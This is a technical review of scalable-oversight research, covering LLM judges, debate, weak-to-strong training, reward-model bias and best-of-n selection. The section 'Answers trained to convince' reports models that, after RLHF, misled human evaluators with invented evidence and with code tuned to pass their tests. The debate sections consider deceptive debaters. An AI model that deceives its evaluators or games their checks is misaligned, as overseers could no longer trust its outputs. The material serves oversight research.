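*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from pairs of responses that differ greatly in correctness but little in appearance. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each of the 350 pairs contains a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Because GPT-4o wrote both, their style reveals little about which is correct. They also used a second model to discard answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their format.

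Language-model judges compared each pair in both orders. A judge got credit if it chose the right answer both times, or chose it once and called a tie the other time. A judge that flipped a coin for each order would score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. So a score below 50% doesn't show that a judge prefers wrong answers. Reward models score each answer separately, so random guessing would give them 50%.

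| Judge | Knowledge | Coding | All four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 33% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 60% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 64% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 93% | 73% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 68% | 100% | 81% |
| Skywork 27B reward model | 60% | 50% | 64% |

When responses are scored only as right or wrong, every pair here has the widest possible gap, yet most of these judges got at least a third of the pairs wrong. The pairs are unusually hard, since GPT-4o had answered each question incorrectly at least once, so the scores don't show how often a judge fails on typical pairs with a wide gap.

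DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high increased its overall score from 71% to 81%, so whether a judge can see a difference depends on its effort as well as on the two responses. The improvement was smaller on knowledge questions, perhaps because thinking longer can't supply a missing fact.

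A judge's ability to see an error also depends on its ability to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues had four models solve the questions as well as judge pairs of answers to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% as a solver and 64% as a judge, and GPT-4o scored 55% and 57%. All four models were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, but the reverse was true of coding, where Claude solved 88% of the problems and judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. The comparison is rough because a guess succeeds at different rates in the two tasks, but it suggests that judging isn't always easier than solving the problem.

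Models may be especially poor at detecting their own errors. On 270 pairs of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, its score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 57% to 54%.

Later scores are higher, though they may not be comparable. In January 2026 results on Wizwand's online leaderboard, *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench*, DeepSeek-V3 ranked first at 84%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80%, seven points more than Tan and colleagues measured, so the prompt, scoring or model version must have differed. All the listed models came out in 2025 or earlier, and today's strongest models may do better.

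A larger judge doesn't always help. *AgentJudgeBench*, a 2026 benchmark of 3,808 tasks in which AI agents use software tools, reports that judges of every size leveled off at 77–82% accuracy on hard tasks when they had no reference answer. A structured scoring guide improved the judges' alignment by up to 6.5 points, but a reference answer sometimes lowered it.

### Answers trained to convince

GPT-4o had no incentive to make the wrong answers in *JudgeBench* convincing, but training on human approval can create one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

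Wen and colleagues used two models with about 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they based the reward on whether each program passed its two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

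Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Neither group knew which version of the model they were judging. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
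|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' correctness barely changed. Before training, the readers rejected a little over half of the wrong answers. Afterwards they rejected only 30–35%, fewer than they would have by guessing. Training had moved these answers from roughly the flat curve to the curve below 50%.

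It seems to have done so partly by removing flaws that people could see. The original reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for the wrong answer, and its invented evidence was more persuasive.

In one pair of wrong programs, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. But the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluators wrote, and the original's clearer layout made its error easy to find. Someone choosing between the two would probably have picked the trained model's program, even though it was worse.

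The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The study used small models from 2023, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The programming reward also imitated the evaluators' habits unusually closely. But developers train models on the approval of people who have little time, so the basic problem extends beyond this experiment.

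### Deferring to a model that is usually right

People can also prefer a wrong answer because they know a capable model gave it. In the first of two experiments, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four questions each about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with two possible answers per question. They made a guess, talked to a chatbot they knew was usually right, and then answered again. The chatbot had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

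The conversations raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the chatbot's own 75%. On the 192 occasions when the chatbot's original answer was wrong, people gave the right answer only 72 times, or 38%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to arguing for the right answer, so people had not caught the error unaided. The overall figure implies that people were right about 82% of the time when the chatbot's original answer was right.

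In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each and researched every question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right on 75%, and the freelancers scored 73–74%. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. It persisted in a group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

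Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment. Seeing the model's answer first may hold back the best researchers as well as help the worst, though ten people are too few to be sure.

A labeler who learns which response the stronger model favors could show the same bias in a pairwise comparison. The favored response would look better to them, whatever its true quality.

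### Why oversight scaling laws don't give an accuracy curve

In their 2025 work on scaling laws for oversight, Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a weaker guard and a stronger, possibly deceptive opponent, and measure how often the guard wins as each side becomes more capable. According to Recchia and colleagues, one of the games was a debate about reading and general-knowledge questions. More capable judges won more often, but the judges' win rate did not change as debaters became more capable.

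Recchia and colleagues point out, however, that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the more capable judges may have known more of the answers rather than been better at evaluating arguments.

A law that relates win rate to the capability gap between supervisor and model can't show how errors depend on the quality gap, because a win rate is an average and doesn't show which comparisons the supervisor gets wrong. Changing the capability gap also changes the responses. A stronger model may make fewer errors, which narrows the typical quality gap, but its remaining errors may be harder to see. A developer who saw a steady win rate wouldn't know whether the supervisor was missing the same kinds of error as before. And if every question has one right and one wrong answer, the gap in correctness never varies, so the results show the supervisor's accuracy at only one gap size.

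To connect the two gaps, researchers would need to record the quality gap in every comparison and draw a separate accuracy curve for each capability gap.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that the method rests on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the proof example, the opponent would point to the division by zero, which would make the hidden part of the gap visible. This helps only if the judge can tell that the objection is valid. A judge who can't follow the algebra may find a confident denial just as convincing.

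There is some evidence that debate works. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better with debate than with "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for an answer that is right only half the time. But according to Jiang and colleagues, most of the positive results for debate come from experiments where the debaters could read material that the judge couldn't. A debater can then reveal a hidden fact by quoting it, but it's harder to reveal an error in reasoning to a judge who doesn't understand the reasoning.

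Kenton and colleagues tested debate more widely in 2024, with weak language models as judges. When the judge had the same material as the debaters, debate could do worse than letting the judge answer alone. They also compared debate with a more realistic form of consultancy, in which the strong model argues for its own answer. Recchia and colleagues summarize the results as showing that debate had no consistent advantage overall. It made judges more accurate when the strong model was wrong and less accurate when it was right.

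Whether debate improves overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. For example, if debate raises accuracy by 20 percentage points on questions the model gets wrong and lowers it by 5 points on the rest, overall accuracy rises only if the model errs on more than 20% of questions. Because a stronger model errs less often, debate would look worse on average, even if it still caught errors that the judge would otherwise miss.

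Recchia and colleagues saw a similar benefit with people. In their first experiment, half of the participants read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before talking to it, and this group was more accurate on the questions the chatbot had got wrong. Overall, this group scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but there was no significant difference in how much the two groups improved.

### Letting the stronger models settle it

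Jiang and colleagues tried replacing debate with a more cooperative discussion. Two strong models that disagree look for the specific claim behind their disagreement, and either may switch to the other's answer. After up to five rounds, a weaker model reads the discussion and decides. The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one was right.

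| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge reads a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two independent sets of arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge reads a cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| Always accept the stronger model's first answer | 64.6% |

The discussion beat debate by 12.9 percentage points, but it probably didn't help the judge see the errors. The strong models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The models in effect made the decision, and on average the judge would have done slightly better by always trusting the stronger model.

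This arrangement does not protect the judge when the models agree on a wrong answer. On the hardest questions, judges were 38–39% accurate after the discussion between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 57–58% when they read the two models' arguments separately. Jiang and colleagues assume the models reason honestly, and say dishonest models would undermine both the discussion and debate.

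Debate seems to make more use of the judge's own ability than cooperative discussion does. When Jiang and colleagues varied the judge, cooperative discussion did 6.3 percentage points better than debate with the weakest judges, but debate did about 3 points better with the stronger ones.

### Critiques and partial knowledge

A critique is simpler than a debate. A model lists possible flaws in a response, and the supervisor checks them. But the critic must first notice the flaw. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Sinha and colleagues that language models often fail to show that a subtly wrong program is wrong, even when they can write a correct one. This is consistent with the coding results in *JudgeBench*.

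In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the freelancers also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. Those with the questions scored 73%, and those without them scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones a weak supervisor most needs help with.

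A supervisor who can't recognize the right answer can sometimes still rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist might not know what disease a patient has but be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* uses such judgments to measure a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. For each question, the developer picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that option's field whether it is correct.

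Suppose there are four options, and the model's answer differs from the ruled-out option 90% of the time. A wrong answer would also differ from it two-thirds of the time, so the model's accuracy is lower than 90%. The estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The developer would need nearly four times as many of these partial answers to get an estimate as precise as one from full answers.

This measures how often the model is wrong but does not show which answers are wrong. It also requires each specialist to be right about the one option they check, so a convincing error in their own field would still distort the estimate.

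## What a stronger model learns from weak labels

A model trained on a weak supervisor's labels can be either more or less accurate than the labels. Tao and Li's larger models, for example, did about as well when trained on a tiny model's labels as when trained on human ones, although the two sets of labels disagreed on almost 40% of pairs. Which happens depends largely on whether the supervisor's errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

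### The right order on a compressed scale

Suppose an expert picks the better response with probability σ(β × gap), and a weak labeler does so with probability σ(*k*β × gap), where *k* is between 0 and 1. The weak labeler's accuracy curve has the same shape as the expert's but lower sensitivity to the gap.

A Bradley-Terry reward model predicts that A beats B with probability σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where *r* is a response's score. Its average training penalty is lowest when this prediction equals the share of labels that favor A. With enough labels from the weak labeler, therefore,

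σ(*r*_A − *r*_B) = σ(*k*β × (*q*_A − *q*_B)),

where *q* is a response's true quality. This holds only if the difference in scores is *k*β times the difference in quality, so each score equals *k*β*q* plus a constant. The reward model recovers the right order on a compressed scale.

With β = 2 and *k* = ¼, the weak labeler is right only 62% of the time at a gap of 1. A reward model fitted to enough of its labels ranks such a pair correctly every time. That model scores the better response 0.5 higher than the worse one, whereas a model fitted to the expert's labels would score it 2 higher.

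The compression matters in reinforcement learning. If the rewards shrink to a quarter of their size and the penalty for drifting from the starting model stays the same, the model changes less than it should. The developer can fix this by cutting the penalty to a quarter as well.

To detect a small gap, the developer also needs about 1/*k*² times as many labels from a weak labeler as from the expert, or 16 times as many in this example.

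The fitted scores can put responses in the right order even if the labeler's accuracy doesn't follow the logistic curve. If a labeler compares every response with every other equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses by their number of wins. Better responses win more often as long as the labeler's accuracy is above 50% and doesn't fall as the gap grows.

Developers rarely label a pair more than once, so label errors have to average out across similar pairs. That works only if the errors have no pattern that the reward model can learn.

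### When the labels contain a bias

Now suppose the weak labeler also likes elaborate answers. Let *f* be 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one. Then

P(choose A) = σ(*k*β × (*q*_A − *q*_B) + *b* × (*f*_A − *f*_B)),

and by the same argument the fitted score is *k*β*q* + *bf* plus a constant. The reward model has learned the bias along with the quality.

The reward model therefore gives elaboration the same weight as the labeler does, equivalent to *b*/(*k*β) points of quality, or 2 points if *b* = 1. Trained on the weak labeler's data, it scores a plain answer of quality 6 at 3 and an elaborate one of quality 5 at 3.5. A million more labels would only make the estimate of that half-point lead more precise. A model trained to maximize the score would elaborate whenever doing so lowered quality by less than 2 points.

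Position bias does less harm if the developer shuffles the order of the responses, because a reward model scores each response separately and so can't learn to prefer whichever came first. Flaws that labelers can't see do more harm. The fitted score reflects only the visible part of quality, so a flaw that no labeler notices doesn't lower the response's score.

### Noise that depends on the pair

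*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyzes two kinds of random error. In the first, every label is wrong with the same probability ε. In the second, a label is right with probability σ(gap/ω), so errors are more common on close pairs. The second kind describes the weak labeler from above, with ω = 1/(*k*β).

Their theory covers DPO and related methods on a simplified task, where a model learns which of two fixed answers is right for each prompt. The model represents prompts as points that form two clusters, one for each answer. If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, the model is almost perfect on new examples after a limited amount of training on noisy labels. This holds for any noise rate ε up to slightly below 50%, and the limit gets closer to 50% as the number of training examples grows.

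The number of examples this requires grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate, so raising the error rate from 10% to 40% multiplies it by 16, and raising it to 45% multiplies it by 64. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the model can only guess. Looser clusters also require more examples.

When errors depend on the gap, Im and Li convert ω into a single equivalent error rate and obtain nearly the same guarantee. Their formula uses the error rate for a typical example on the side of its cluster nearest the other cluster, where errors are most common. The guarantee therefore does not improve when a weak labeler is more reliable on easier examples, and is probably too cautious for such a labeler.

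They also trained Llama models on statements that express or reject a trait, such as a desire to remove safety precautions. With both kinds of noise, accuracy held up better on the trait whose clusters were farther apart. The distance between clusters depended on the model as well as the data. An 8-billion-parameter model separated the statements better than a 3-billion-parameter one and tolerated more noise. A version of the larger model already trained to follow instructions did best. This may be one reason a stronger model can learn more from the same weak labels, though three models aren't much evidence.

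Robust DPO, one of several noise-resistant methods that Im and Li list, assumes one error rate for all pairs. If that rate is ε and a share *s* of the recorded labels favor a response, the share without errors would be (*s* − ε)/(1 − 2ε), so a developer who knows ε can undo the noise. The correction goes wrong when errors depend on the pair. Suppose a labeler errs on 38% of close pairs and 2% of wide ones, and the developer uses the average of 20% for both:

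| Pairs | Labels that favor the better response | After correcting for 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 62% | 70% |
| Wide | 98% | 130% |
| Misleading | 40% | 33% |

A share of 130% is impossible, so training would keep pushing the two responses in wide pairs further apart, though their order would still be right. The last row adds some pairs on which the worse response looks better. On those pairs, the correction makes the model more confident in the wrong response, because it treats every departure from 50% as being in the right direction but too small.

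Im and Li expect their guarantee to still hold if each example has its own error rate, with the average rate replacing ε. They expect larger errors if an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. A blind spot is closer to the adversarial case, because a labeler who has one mislabels a whole group of similar examples.

### Performance gap recovered

In weak-to-strong training, researchers usually compare the student with two other models, the weak "teacher" that labeled its data and a "ceiling" model, which is a copy of the student trained on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

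PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

A PGR of 0 means the student is only as good as its teacher, and 100% means the weak labels did no harm.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model on half of HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. This teacher labeled the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from its labels. On held-out pairs, the teacher was right 74.03% of the time, the student 75.74% and the ceiling model 79.34%, so the PGR is 1.71/5.31, or 32%.

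PGR becomes meaningless when the teacher is nearly as good as the ceiling. In another of their experiments, the teacher scored 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%. The student scored 88.79%, which gives a PGR of 1,025% for a gain of 0.82 percentage points over the teacher.

PGR also doesn't show which errors the student corrected. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, a teacher gets 20 close pairs and 10 wide pairs wrong, and the ceiling gets every pair right. A student that fixes 10 of the close pairs and a student that fixes all 10 wide pairs both have a PGR of 33%, but fixing the wide pairs would prevent far more harm.

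### GPT-4 with a much weaker teacher

In 2023, Burns and colleagues experimented with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. They fine-tuned small models on correct labels, then used those models' labels to train larger ones. The table shows how much of the gap the larger models recovered when they simply trained on the weak labels.

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
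|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, as two-way choices | Over 20% with even the weakest teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles, finding the best first move | Near 0% with the weakest teachers, over 40% when the teacher was close to the student in size |
| Reward modeling, predicting human preferences between chatbot responses | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

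Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by the smallest margin on reward modeling, the task closest to the weak supervision of chatbots. Burns and colleagues left the reason open. Random errors in the human reference labels wouldn't explain it, because if each label had the same chance of being wrong, the accuracies of the teacher, the student and the strong ceiling would all shrink toward 50% by the same factor, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) would stay the same. A bias in the reference labels could matter more. The teacher learned from people's preferences, so if a student ignored one of people's biases, its correct answers would be scored as wrong wherever the reference labels had that bias.

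The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its teacher more often than the teacher was right. If a teacher is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share at least a third of the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though all were trained to imitate the teacher.

Copying also increased during training. When the teacher was much weaker, a student's accuracy on reward modeling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, but identifying the peak required correct labels.

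To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this "confidence loss" raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The loss slightly hurt the performance of smaller students, which makes sense if it works by drawing on the student's existing knowledge, since smaller students have less of it.

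Other remedies were just as specific to the task. Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped with chess but not with reward modeling. For reward modeling, first training the student to write responses like those in the comparison data, without showing it which ones people had preferred, raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points.

These results may be too optimistic about humans supervising a superhuman model. The students had not learned to imitate small language models, but a future model trained on human writing may predict a human labeler's mistakes very well. The students had also probably seen similar tasks solved correctly in their training data, which won't be true of tasks that no human can do.

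### Why a student can beat its teacher

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) offer one explanation in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They point out that a weak model that mislabels an example will mislabel it every time, so its errors aren't random noise. The student benefits because wrongly labeled examples often have correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same text.

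Suppose a teacher labels ten paraphrases of one question and gets seven right. A student that recognizes the paraphrases as equivalent will give all ten the same answer. The right answer contradicts three of the teacher's labels and the wrong one contradicts seven, so training favors the right answer, even on the three paraphrases the teacher got wrong.

If the teacher had been wrong on seven of the ten, the student would have learned to be wrong on all of them. Lang and colleagues therefore assume that the teacher's errors are scattered among correct labels, and that it is wrong on fewer than half of the examples it labels in each class. They also assume that the student usually gives neighboring examples the same answer. Earlier theories of this type assumed that it always did, which isn't true of real models.

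What a student learns also depends on the representation it starts with. Lang and colleagues describe a crude teacher that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves other reviews unlabeled. A student that only counts words can reproduce these rules exactly and learn nothing more. A student that starts with a good representation of sentences does better than the rules on the reviews they cover, and reasonably well on the reviews the teacher left unlabeled.

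Under this theory, a stronger model can more easily correct a weak supervisor's errors if they fall roughly at random among pairs of responses that are close in quality, because pairs similar to a mislabeled one will usually have correct labels. It can't correct systematic errors this way. For example, if a labeler accepts every well-written proof that divides by zero, the proofs most similar to a mislabeled one are also mislabeled.

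Other theoretical work, including that of Charikar and colleagues (2024), ties the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, when models predict numbers rather than categories, a student can beat its teacher by at least the amount they disagree.

For example, suppose a teacher scores answers with an average squared error of 4, of which 3 comes from erratic mistakes with no pattern the student can express and 1 from a preference for long answers. The student can represent quality and length, so its best fit to the teacher's scores is quality plus the length preference. This reduces the average squared error from 4 to 1, and the improvement of 3 equals the student's average squared disagreement with the teacher. But the student keeps the whole length preference,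 because it can represent that perfectly.

In this example the student improves only by failing to fit some of the teacher's errors. A more flexible student, or one trained for longer, may fit those errors too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns against training the student for too long, which is consistent with the drop in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw. Disagreement alone isn't a good sign, since a student that answered at random would often disagree with its teacher.

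### When the comparisons change

A student could beat its teacher on the kind of data it trained on and still fail on other kinds. Le and colleagues tested this with pairs of Llama models and pairs of Qwen models, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each teacher and student on one dataset and tested them on the other two of the same type, which had different prompts, response styles and labeling rules.

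Students trained in the ordinary way kept their advantage over their teachers on unfamiliar data. They beat their teachers on 22 of the 24 tests with unfamiliar data, compared with 9 of the 12 tests with familiar data. Their average gain was also larger on unfamiliar data, at 2.4 percentage points compared with 1.2.

On unfamiliar data, though, the students were on average 6.37 points less accurate than a model of the same size trained on that dataset's original labels. Most of this gap came from training on a different dataset, since a student trained on the first dataset's original labels would still have fallen 5.22 points short. Weak labels accounted for the other 1.15 points, and they lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, 1.01 points, on familiar data.

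Individual cases varied widely. In the transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpfulness data, the Llama teacher was right on 53.0% of pairs and the student on 54.4%, both close to guessing. A student trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 61.0%, 6.6 points higher than the student trained on weak labels.

The confidence loss did little to help these reward models. The students that used it fell 6.27 points short on unfamiliar data and 1.56 on familiar data. Le and colleagues had more success with a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations of the responses close to those it had before training. The penalty reduced the average accuracy lost by using weak labels on unfamiliar data from 1.15 points to 0.23. But one Qwen student was still 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic's data.

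The tests probably missed some inherited bias. The preferred response was the longer one in 56–59% of pairs in all three helpfulness datasets, but in only 34–43% in all three harmlessness datasets. A student that learned to prefer longer responses from one helpfulness dataset would therefore also have done better on the other two. Le and colleagues also did not sort the pairs by quality gap, so the 1.15 points could come from minor errors on close pairs or from serious ones on wide pairs.

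### Labels from a rule

A developer can also label pairs without judging them. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had two small Qwen models answer the same prompts. They always labeled the 3-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. They then used DPO on these pairs to train Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions.

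| Model or training data | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 45.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B before this training | 57.2 |
| After training on the 3B-over-1.5B rule | 63.4 |
| After training on Tülu 3's original preference data | 63.0 |

The original data had used much larger models to write the responses and GPT-4o to judge them, at a cost of about $10,000 for the judging alone. The rule did just as well, and the student ended up about 6 points above the better of its two sources. (It wasn't free of strong supervision altogether, because its earlier training had used responses written by people and by GPT-4o.)

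The rule's labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the pairs. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels instead, the student averaged 62.9, so correcting the labels that differed didn't help overall.

A short calculation suggests why those errors did so little harm. Suppose the difference in quality between the two models' responses varies from prompt to prompt along a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *s*. A pair with a gap of *g* is then one where the larger model's response is either better by *g* or worse by *g*. Comparing the height of the bell curve at those two points gives

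P(the rule is right) = σ(2*m* × *g* / *s*²).

This is the logistic accuracy curve with a sensitivity of 2*m*/*s*², and it comes from a rule that can be applied without reading the responses. If GPT-4o's labels are correct, *m* is about 0.86*s*. The rule is then right on 54% of pairs with a gap of 0.1*s*, 85% at *s* and 97% at 2*s*. Its errors fall mostly on close pairs, as the optimistic hypothesis about weak supervisors requires. A logistic accuracy curve therefore doesn't prove that a labeler can perceive quality.

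The rule is also biased, because its labels favor any feature that is more common in the larger model's responses. The effect can be strong. Geng and colleagues studied a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. After they trained it to prefer responses with three headings over otherwise comparable ones with two, it wrote 81. Training it to imitate the three-heading responses instead lowered its average from 5.9 to 4.4. The preference training had taught the model to add headings, and it added far more than the examples contained. A student might exaggerate a labeler's slight preference for headings in the same way.

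To see how the size of the gap matters, Geng and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the responses on a five-point scale. The student improved more as the average gap in rating between the two models' responses widened, up to about 0.55. Wider gaps brought no further gain. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred responses, the student gained less than the gap would predict, perhaps because that model was so much weaker than the student.

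The student got worse in two pairings, where the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred responses and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. During training, the student became less likely to write either response. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most damage when both responses are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good answers even when the labels are correct.

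They also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on how close it is to the correct direction. Training moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. Even if both teachers point mostly the wrong way, the difference between them points partly the right way, because the better one is closer to the correct direction. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs with those accuracies improve the student once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

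An error that both teachers share equally cancels out in this subtraction. Errors that only the better teacher makes remain, and they do the most harm when the student already makes them. The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, which is nearly always true of random directions in a large space but may be less true of language models trained on much the same text.

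The strongest model available has no better model to learn from, but its developer can still train it on comparisons between its responses and a smaller model's. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter version. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, but fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels.

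## Choosing the best of several close answers

Developers also use weak supervisors to choose among answers without training a model on the choices. In best-of-n selection, a model writes *n* responses to one prompt, the supervisor scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. If four responses have qualities of 9, 7, 7 and 6, a perfect supervisor picks the 9, while a supervisor that can't tell them apart gets 7.25 on average, no better than a single response from the model.

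### Why the candidates are close

Best-of-n selection involves harder comparisons than many tests of a judge do, because every candidate answers the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, audited best-of-n selection on 5,000 prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the responses' reference scores, and differences between responses to the same prompt accounted for the other 19%. Two responses to the same prompt therefore typically differed in score by less than half as much as two responses picked at random from the whole set.

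Landesberg's candidates came from several sources. In practice, candidates often come from one model, which probably makes them even closer in quality. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalyzed a small sample of related data in which GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, had scored each response separately. GPT-4.1-nano gave equal scores on 12 of the 14 pairs where one model had written both responses under the same instructions, but on only 2 of the 20 pairs where one response was deliberately bad.

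### The share of the gain that selection captures

Suppose the quality of a model's responses to a prompt is normally distributed with standard deviation *s* (the spread). The supervisor's score for each response is its quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The correlation between score and quality is then *s*/√(*s*² + 1).

The scores have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + 1), so the highest of *n* scores is on average *m* × √(*s*² + 1) above the mean, where *m* depends only on *n*. (For four candidates, *m* is 1.03.) On average, a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + 1) of that lead is quality and the rest is error. Multiplying the two gives the gain in quality from selection:

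gain = *m* × *s*²/√(*s*² + 1).

A perfect supervisor would gain *m* × *s*. Dividing the first gain by this one gives *s*/√(*s*² + 1), which is the correlation between score and quality. Selection therefore captures that share of the possible gain, however many candidates there are. Landesberg derives the same result. The table shows the gains for four candidates.

| Spread of quality, *s* | Accuracy on a random pair | Possible gain | Gain captured | Share captured |
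|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 2.06 | 1.84 | 89% |
| 1 | 75% | 1.03 | 0.73 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.51 | 0.23 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.26 | 0.06 | 24% |

When the spread falls from 1 to 0.25, the possible gain falls to a quarter, but the gain captured falls to about a twelfth. The supervisor still loses less quality relative to a perfect supervisor, 0.19 points at a spread of 0.25 compared with 0.30 points at a spread of 1. Errors among very close candidates do little harm here, but the developer pays for four responses and gets almost nothing from the extra three.

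### Whether gaps shrink as a model improves

If training narrows the spread of a model's responses, a supervisor becomes less useful as the model gets better. Llama 2 provides some evidence of this narrowing. Meta collected its comparisons in batches and used newer versions of the chatbot to write the responses in later batches. Touvron and colleagues report that the share of pairs rated "negligibly better / unsure" rose over time, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. However, the same trend would appear if the newer versions' mistakes were just as serious but harder to notice.

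Selection itself should narrow the gaps. If quality is normally distributed, the best of four responses varies about 30% less across draws than a single response. A model that learned to imitate perfectly chosen winners would therefore have a spread in quality about 30% smaller. With the supervisor in the *s* = 1 row of the table, the reduction would be about 14%.

For reinforcement learning, the effect depends on how response quality is distributed. If the distribution is normal and the reward measures quality correctly, ideal training with a penalty for drift raises the average and leaves the spread unchanged. If the distribution has a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, training removes much of that tail and the spread shrinks. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined 8,192 responses from one model to each of four prompts,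 scored by a large reward model. All four distributions had the longer tail on the bad side. Four prompts is a very small sample, but the result suggests that gaps would narrow at first.

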